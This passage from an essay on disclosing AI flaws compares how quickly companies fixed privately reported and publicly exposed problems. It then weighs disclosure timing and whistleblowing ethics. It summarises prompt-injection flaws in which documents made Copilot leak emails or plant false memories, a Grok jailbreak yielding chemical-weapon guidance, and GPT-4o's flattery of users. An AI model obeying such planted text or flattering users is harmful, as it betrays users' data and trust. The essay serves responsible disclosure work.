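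The best-documented case from 2026 also involved Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* gives the dates for a flaw that let a malicious document make Copilot leak a user's emails. The researcher reported it on October 16, 2025. Microsoft confirmed 27 days later that it could reproduce the problem, started releasing a fix 105 days after that, and finished eight days later, on March 5, 2026, 140 days after the report. The researcher then published the details. Microsoft fixed a related problem, in which a document could plant false memories in Copilot, by December 6.

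Another Copilot flaw took even longer to fix. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the security company reported it in December 2025 and Microsoft patched it on August 18, 2026, at least 230 days later. Varonis had seen no evidence of attacks.

These flaws recur because an AI assistant reads its user's instructions and a stranger's text the same way. Gruss called this a basic design flaw. Microsoft can close one data leak after another, but someone who finds a new way to get data out can use the same trick again.

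### The dates side by side

The table adds two cases, the leak of Meta's chatbot rules and OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal. A range means the sources give only a month or leave the exact date of notice unclear.

| Case | Who heard first | Discovery | Notice | Publication | Correction | Correction time in days | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Public and OpenAI | April 24–27, 2025 | April 24–27 | April 24–27 | April 29 | 2–5 | Old version restored |
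| Grok's antisemitic posts | Public | July 8, 2025 | July 8 | July 8 | July 8–9 | Under 1 | Update removed, account frozen |
| Grok's sexualized images | Public | Late December 2025 | By January 4, 2026 | By January 4 | January 14, incomplete | At least 10 | Feature restricted, then partly blocked |
| ChatGPT's training data | OpenAI | July 11, 2023 | August 30 | November 28 | By about November 28 | At most about 90 | Filter |
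| Training data, variation | OpenAI | January 2024 | January 24 | March 19 | By January 29 | At most 5 | Wider filter |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | January 2025 | January | June 11 | May | 90–150 | Patch |
| Copirate | Microsoft | By October 2025 | October 16 | After the fix | March 5, 2026 | 140 | Patch |
| CoSnitch | Microsoft | By December 2025 | December | August 18, 2026 | August 18 | 230–260 | Patch |
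| Meta's chatbot rules | Reuters | Unknown | August 1–14, 2025 | August 14 | By August 14 | At most 13 | Passages deleted |
| Medicare portal | Services Australia | By August 12, 2026 | September 10 | September 24 | Unknown | Unknown | Portal repaired |

### Is publicity really faster?

Wider publicity didn't always bring a faster correction. The Grok images caused an international scandal, yet X took at least 10 days to announce a block, which then didn't work properly. Within five days, OpenAI blocked the variation that Breitenbach and Wood found, though hardly anyone had heard of it.

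How easy each problem was to fix explains the speed of correction better than who knew about it. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts both followed updates that were only hours or days old, so the companies could revert to the previous version. OpenAI already had a filter for the first form of the training-data flaw and only needed to widen it. Copilot had no earlier version that could read email safely, so rolling back could not fix EchoLeak. X could presumably have disabled image editing entirely in an afternoon, but it wanted to keep the feature.

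The cases also differed in urgency. The public ones were already hurting people, while none of the privately reported flaws was known to have hurt anyone. A sensible company would fix the public cases faster even if it ignored the news. The finders also put less pressure on Microsoft than they might have. Aim chose to wait until the fix was complete, and all three Copilot flaws in the table took 90 days or more. By comparison, suppliers met Project Zero's 90-day deadline for about 85% of the ordinary software flaws it reported, so private reporting is not slow in itself.

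The best evidence for publicity comes from comparing two responses by xAI. In July 2025, it acted within hours when Grok's posts embarrassed it. That October, Rich Barton-Cooper, an AI safety research manager, emailed the company about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with evidence that Grok would give guidance on building a chemical weapon. He reports that he got only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). A jailbreak may be harder to fix than a bad update, but that doesn't explain why nobody wrote back. xAI may have fixed the problem without telling him.

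That report became known only because Barton-Cooper wrote about it nine or ten months later. Most people whose reports disappear probably don't publish an article, and publishing may be dangerous if the flaw hasn't been fixed. The privately reported cases with known dates therefore leave out many of the worst failures.

They also leave out many successful fixes. A company that quietly fixes a hosted chatbot in two days has little reason to announce it, and the finder may not be allowed to. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from discussing even resolved ones without consent. In 2026, Microsoft did publish a CVE record for a Copilot flaw it had already fixed, citing transparency, although customers had nothing to install. Other companies often publish no such record. ThreatCluster describes AI vendors, including GitHub,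 that issued neither CVE numbers nor public advisories for flaws researchers had reported to them.

The table also leaves out most public complaints. It includes GPT-4o and Grok because the complaints about them became famous, but millions of people have posted a chatbot's bad answer, and nearly all of those posts got no response.

This kind of selection could make the channels appear in the wrong order. Suppose finders make 100 private reports. Companies fix 60 within 10 days without saying anything and ignore 30. They fix the other 10 in about 140 days, and the finders then publish. Suppose users also make 100 public complaints. Five become scandals, which companies fix in two days, and the other 95 get no response. Someone who studied only the published cases would conclude that fixes take two days after a public complaint and 140 after a private report. But a private report would have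 a 70% chance of a fix, usually within 10 days, and a public complaint only a 5% chance. These numbers are invented, and different ones would favor publicity, but the table can't show which are closer to the truth.

A quick response may also be shallow, as Musk's remark about Grok suggests. This can happen after private reports too. OpenAI's first filter followed one, and someone got around it within weeks. But private reporting does give a company time to discover that its first attempt has failed. When Microsoft's April fix for EchoLeak turned out to be incomplete, the details were still secret. X's block on sexualized images failed in public, while millions of people could test it.

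### A fairer comparison

A randomized trial could separate the effect of publicity from these other differences. Every developer in the trial would get a full private report. For half of the flaws, chosen at random, the finder would also publish a short warning, without reproduction details, on the same day. An outside tester who didn't know which flaws had been publicized would then run the same tests every week and record when the failure rate fell below an agreed level. Testing would have to continue for several months after that to catch shallow fixes.

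The analysis would have to include flaws that nobody fixed, counting how long each had gone unfixed, because leaving them out would make the channel that companies ignored most often look faster than it was. If publicity doubled the rate at which companies fixed flaws, about 65 corrected flaws, split evenly between the two groups, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller effect would require more. Random assignment would be reckless for a flaw that a warning alone could help someone exploit, so the trial couldn't cover the most dangerous cases. The trial would also measure the effect of an ordinary public warning, which may be much weaker than that of an international scandal.

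A register of reports would be easier to set up than a trial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports and publish how long each model's developer takes to fix them. To compare channels, it would also need to log public complaints and record, before anyone knew the outcome, how serious each problem looked and how hard it looked to fix. Finders would choose their own channels, so the results would be weaker evidence than a trial's. But the register would count reports, such as the one Barton-Cooper sent to xAI, from the day they arrived, whether or not anyone replied.

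## How should someone holding evidence choose a channel?

Someone with evidence of harm today can't wait for a trial or a register to show which channel is fastest. They have to guess how soon the company would act on a private report or a public one, how many people would misuse what they published, and how publication would affect anyone in the records. An economic model from software security shows how to combine some of these guesses.

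### How long should a company get?

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, asked how long a coordinator such as CERT/CC should keep a vulnerability private to minimize the total cost to society. In their model, the coordinator sets a protected period, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Developing a patch faster is more expensive for the vendor, but a delay increases customers' losses, because attackers may find the flaw on their own and the danger grows once the coordinator publishes. The vendor bears only part of these losses.

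Because of that last assumption, the vendor typically patches later than is best for society. The coordinator can correct this by shortening the protected period. In some cases the vendor then releases its patch on the day the period ends, which resembles the cluster of fixes Project Zero saw just after its 90-day deadline.

In an invented example, a flaw costs customers $10,000 a day while it is secret and $50,000 a day once it is public, until the vendor patches it. The vendor bears 20% of these losses. It needs at least 30 days to write a patch, and saves $4,000 for each extra day it takes. While the flaw is secret, a day's delay costs the vendor $2,000 and saves it $4,000, so it waits. Once the flaw is public, a day's delay costs it $10,000 and still saves only $4,000, so the vendor will have the patch ready by the time the flaw becomes public if it can.

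| Protected period | Customers' losses | Vendor's savings from delay | Net cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| 30 days | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| 90 days | $900,000 | $240,000 | $660,000 |

The best delay before publication here is just long enough for the vendor to respond if it starts at once. Immediate publication is the worst choice because no amount of pressure can make the vendor respond faster than that.

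Arora and colleagues also found that giving the vendor more time doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, the coordinator should publish sooner. But their ability to do so can raise the total cost by leaving other users worse off. For example, a vendor whose largest customers have already protected themselves may have less reason to hurry for the rest.

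The model suits a coordinator that handles many reports and has a policy vendors believe it will follow. A person with one finding and no reputation may not be able to set a credible deadline. They may have to choose between publishing now and reporting privately in the hope that the vendor acts.

### A rough sum for a single disclosure

Let *h* be the harm a flaw does each day, *m* the extra harm each day from misuse after publication, and *P* the one-off privacy damage from publishing. The company takes *Fp* days to fix the flaw if the holder publishes, and *Fc* days after a private report. Publishing now does less harm when

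(*h* + *m*) × *Fp* + *P* < *h* × *Fc*.

Suppose thieves are already using the passage that makes the pharmacy chatbot reveal other people's prescriptions, and they expose four customers a day (*h* = 4). The company would fix the flaw 10 days after publication or 60 days after a private report. These numbers are invented, and the totals count exposed customers.

| What the holder would publish | Total if published now | Total if reported privately | Less harmful choice |
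|---|---|---|---|
| The passage, leading to 8 extra thefts a day | (4 + 8) × 10 = 120 | 4 × 60 = 240 | Publish |
| The passage, leading to 30 extra thefts a day | (4 + 30) × 10 = 340 | 240 | Report privately |
| The passage, with 8 extra thefts a day, and 150 customers' records as proof | 120 + 150 = 270 | 240 | Report privately |

In the last row, the holder could remove the 150 records before publishing. The total would fall back to 120, and publishing would again be the less harmful choice.

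With 8 extra thefts a day and no records attached, publishing is better only if the company would take more than 30 days to act on a private report. Anthropic and Project Zero are moving to 30-day deadlines for many flaws. If the company met such a deadline, publishing immediately would have no advantage.

The holder can often do better than either choice by telling the public that the flaw exists and sending the passage only to the company. Suppose the announcement leads to one extra theft a day, and the company, under somewhat less pressure, takes 20 days to fix it. The total is then (4 + 1) × 20 = 100 thefts, lower than any other total in the example.

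### What the sum leaves out

The holder doesn't know any of these numbers. If there is a one-in-four chance that misuse will reach 60 thefts a day instead of 8, the expected total for publishing rises from 120 to 250, enough to reverse the choice in the first row.

Uncertainty about whether the company will act matters just as much. In the case with 30 extra thefts a day, suppose there is a 10% chance that the company ignores a private report for a year. The expected total for private reporting then rises from 240 thefts to 362, which is worse than the 340 for publishing at once. If the holder instead publishes after 90 days of inaction, and the company then takes its usual 10 days, the expected total falls to 286. A deadline is therefore valuable even if most companies would have acted without one, because it limits the damage from those that wouldn't.

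This calculation also leaves out anything customers might do to protect themselves. If a public warning led enough of them to delete their chat histories to halve the thefts, publishing in the case with 30 extra thefts would lead to 170 thefts instead of 340, fewer than with private reporting. Warnings are most valuable when a fix is slow and users can protect themselves in the meantime.

When a model has open weights, there may never be a fix date to include in the calculation. The useful comparison is then between the harm a warning would prevent each day and the harm it would add.

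Disclosure also affects how companies behave later. A company that has seen an ignored report become public may answer the next one. It may also start keeping fewer records, as some employees said Meta did after Frances Haugen's leak. A calculation based only on the current flaw leaves out these effects, so it can be wrong in either direction.

Finally, the harms can be added directly because each one in the example is an exposed customer. With the companion chatbot, the holder would have to decide how many exposed conversations are as bad as one person's self-harm, and there is no accepted answer. Even with a common unit, publication usually exposes different people from those it protects. Someone who exposes 100 customers to spare 120 others has reduced the total, but the 100 never agreed to it. The sum is more useful for finding which guess the decision depends on than for settling whether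 publication is right.

### When may an employee go public?

Suppose an engineer at the companion chatbot company finds in tests that the product encourages self-harm in 3% of long conversations. She tells her manager in March and the head of safety in April, but neither does anything.

Going public is the most contentious next step for someone holding evidence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) considers public whistleblowing the kind that raises the most ethical questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains that many business ethicists think going public needs a special justification because employees owe their firms some loyalty. Others reply that a job is an exchange of labor for money, which isn't enough to create a duty of loyalty.

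The philosopher Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public about a product's safety if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have then exhausted the company's internal channels, including the board. In *DeGeorge's Conditions*, Lee quotes two more conditions that De George set for going public to be a moral obligation. The engineer must have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and there must be strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

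By this rule, the engineer at the chatbot company isn't yet permitted to go public, because she hasn't gone to the board. If the board ignores her too, she would be permitted to go public but probably not obliged to. Her test records might convince an outsider, but strong evidence that publicity would get this kind of flaw fixed is hard to find. De George also takes into account how whistleblowing would harm her. Tyler Shultz reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator, and he and his family faced the company's lawyers, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

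De George's rule seems too strict about internal channels and too lenient about evidence. In the earlier example, 600 of the chatbot's conversations went wrong each day. If the board meets every three months, waiting for one meeting could mean another 54,000 bad conversations. The rule also requires convincing documents only when going public is an obligation. An employee who has seen one terrible AI transcript may sincerely believe that a product is dangerous when it isn't, so permission to go public should also require good evidence.

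Michael Davis, another philosopher, objects that preventing harm is a poor explanation of what whistleblowers do. They often suffer badly for it and prevent nothing, and sometimes the harm is already over. Davis tests this on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. Boisjoly later testified to the presidential commission investigating the disaster, when it was too late to prevent those deaths.

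Davis thinks the point of whistleblowing is to avoid complicity. An employee must speak out if she believes that her company is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she publicly reveals what she knows. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* calls this a justification based on the "distribution of guilt". Defenders of De George's approach reply that Davis has misread both it and some of the famous cases.

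If the engineer's job is to make the chatbot's conversations last longer, Davis's theory would require her to go public, even if she expects the company to ignore the story. A colleague in payroll who knows just as much might have a much weaker duty. The theory applies only to current insiders, so her duty would apparently end if she resigned, even though the chatbot would be just as dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this limit counterintuitive because it implies that Edward Snowden was not a whistleblower.

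Avoiding complicity also gives her little guidance on what to publish. She could stop being complicit by releasing a summary of her tests. If she posted users' conversations instead, she would wrong those users in a new way.

Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, pays more attention to how people disclose. Her subject is the illegal disclosure of state secrets, which she thinks is ordinarily wrong in a democracy because it interferes with a division of power that citizens have decided on together. It may still be justified if the government is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy the public ought to know about and debate. The person disclosing should generally try lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think them useless, and should take serious precautions against harm, including editing the material and choosing recipients carefully.

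Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the NSA, didn't try internal channels. Delmas accepts this because four earlier NSA whistleblowers had used lawful means and suffered for it. One, Thomas Drake, faced charges under the Espionage Act. Snowden also gave his documents to journalists, who edited them cautiously.

Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, took a concern to a superior, who told her to "drop it". She later gave WikiLeaks more than 750,000 documents, including diplomatic cables that identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. WikiLeaks first published selected cables with newspapers that removed names, but in September 2011 it released all of them unredacted. Delmas thinks that Manning and WikiLeaks took too little care with the cables. In her view, this counts against Manning's justification but doesn't necessarily defeat it, given how much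 the public learned.

These conditions need some adjusting for a company. Citizens didn't decide what an AI developer may keep secret, so the engineer needs less justification for breaking its secrecy. But the developer's users have as strong a claim to protection as the people who confided in diplomats.

The public ought to know the chatbot's failure rate, so the engineer meets Delmas's condition about the subject. She has also tried to raise the problem internally, and needn't go to the board if she has good reason to expect it to do nothing. But a regulator is also a lawful channel, so she should try one unless none could or would act. If she then goes to the press, she should give journalists her test results without users' conversations. Of the three philosophers, Delmas gives her the most practical advice, because the conditions cover whether she may speak, what she releases and to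 whom.

### Staged release

Staged release is one way to do this. The holder preserves the evidence, removes what could hurt people, notifies the developer and sets a deadline, escalates to a regulator if necessary, and then publishes the finding, though each step has exceptions.

The engineer should save all her test conversations, including those that went well, because she needs both the successes and the failures to calculate a failure rate. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that reports need to include the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most reporting forms only have a field for the model's name. Where she can, she should save session identifiers instead of copies of real users' chats. She should not save child sexual abuse material, but report it directly to the authorities.

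Next, she should prepare a full report for the company and a public version without personal data or reproduction details. The public version can include personal data if the person it describes has agreed. It can also include prompts if every affected developer has fixed the flaw, or if attackers already share them so widely that withholding them would only hinder defenders.

The notice to the company should give a publication date and, for behavior like this, a target failure rate. It should also state whether the problem is already public. Organizations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to handle first, but only two of the reporting forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked for it.

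Someone holding evidence can skip the waiting period if the company has already had a fair chance to act. The engineer's reports in March and April gave her company notice, so giving it another 90 days would only reward it for ignoring her. If people are in immediate danger, she should warn them at the same time as she notifies the company, and keep the details private.

She can also skip direct contact if the company is likely to retaliate. For companies with a history of threatening people who report flaws, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests reporting anonymously, asking a coordinator to pass on the report without naming its source, or publishing independently. It still recommends that people do their best to let the company fix the problem first. Using a coordinator means giving up some control. Once CERT/CC has a report, it manages the timetable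 and makes the final decision on what, if anything, to publish on its own website.

A regulator is the natural next step if the company misses the deadline. It may be able to demand internal records, so the engineer needn't take them herself. The law is also more likely to protect her for going to an authority than to a newspaper, so an employee has reason to take this step early. If no authority covers the problem, she can skip this step. If one does but moves slowly, she can report to it and publish without waiting for the outcome.

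The last step is to publish the finding: what the system does, how often, in which versions, when the company learned of it, and what users can do. The holder should withhold this only if the bare finding would show attackers what to do and users couldn't protect themselves. Some people can't legally publish on a deadline. Since September 2021, China has barred researchers from publishing a vulnerability's details before a fix is available, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). They also can't share those details with overseas organizations other than the vendor. Those rules cover security vulnerabilities in network products, so they may not apply to a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

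The most serious objection to staged release is that it warns the company first, giving it time to identify the source, dismiss her, and prepare its own account. Brian Martin argues in *Don't Blow the Whistle!* that openly taking a disclosure to those in authority is usually disastrous for both the whistleblower and efforts to stop the wrongdoing. He thinks legal protection usually fails too, and that people should give more thought to leaking.

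This objection is strong for employees but much weaker for an outsider with no job there to lose, such as the psychologist who tested the same chatbot. It also doesn't justify publishing everything, because it only counts against giving notice openly. The engineer could give her public version to a journalist, who would put the findings to the company without naming her. Meta deleted its rules on romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about them in much this way. But if only three people at the company have seen her test results, a journalist can do little to hide their source. She needs to decide whether she could bear being identified before she sends the results to anyone.
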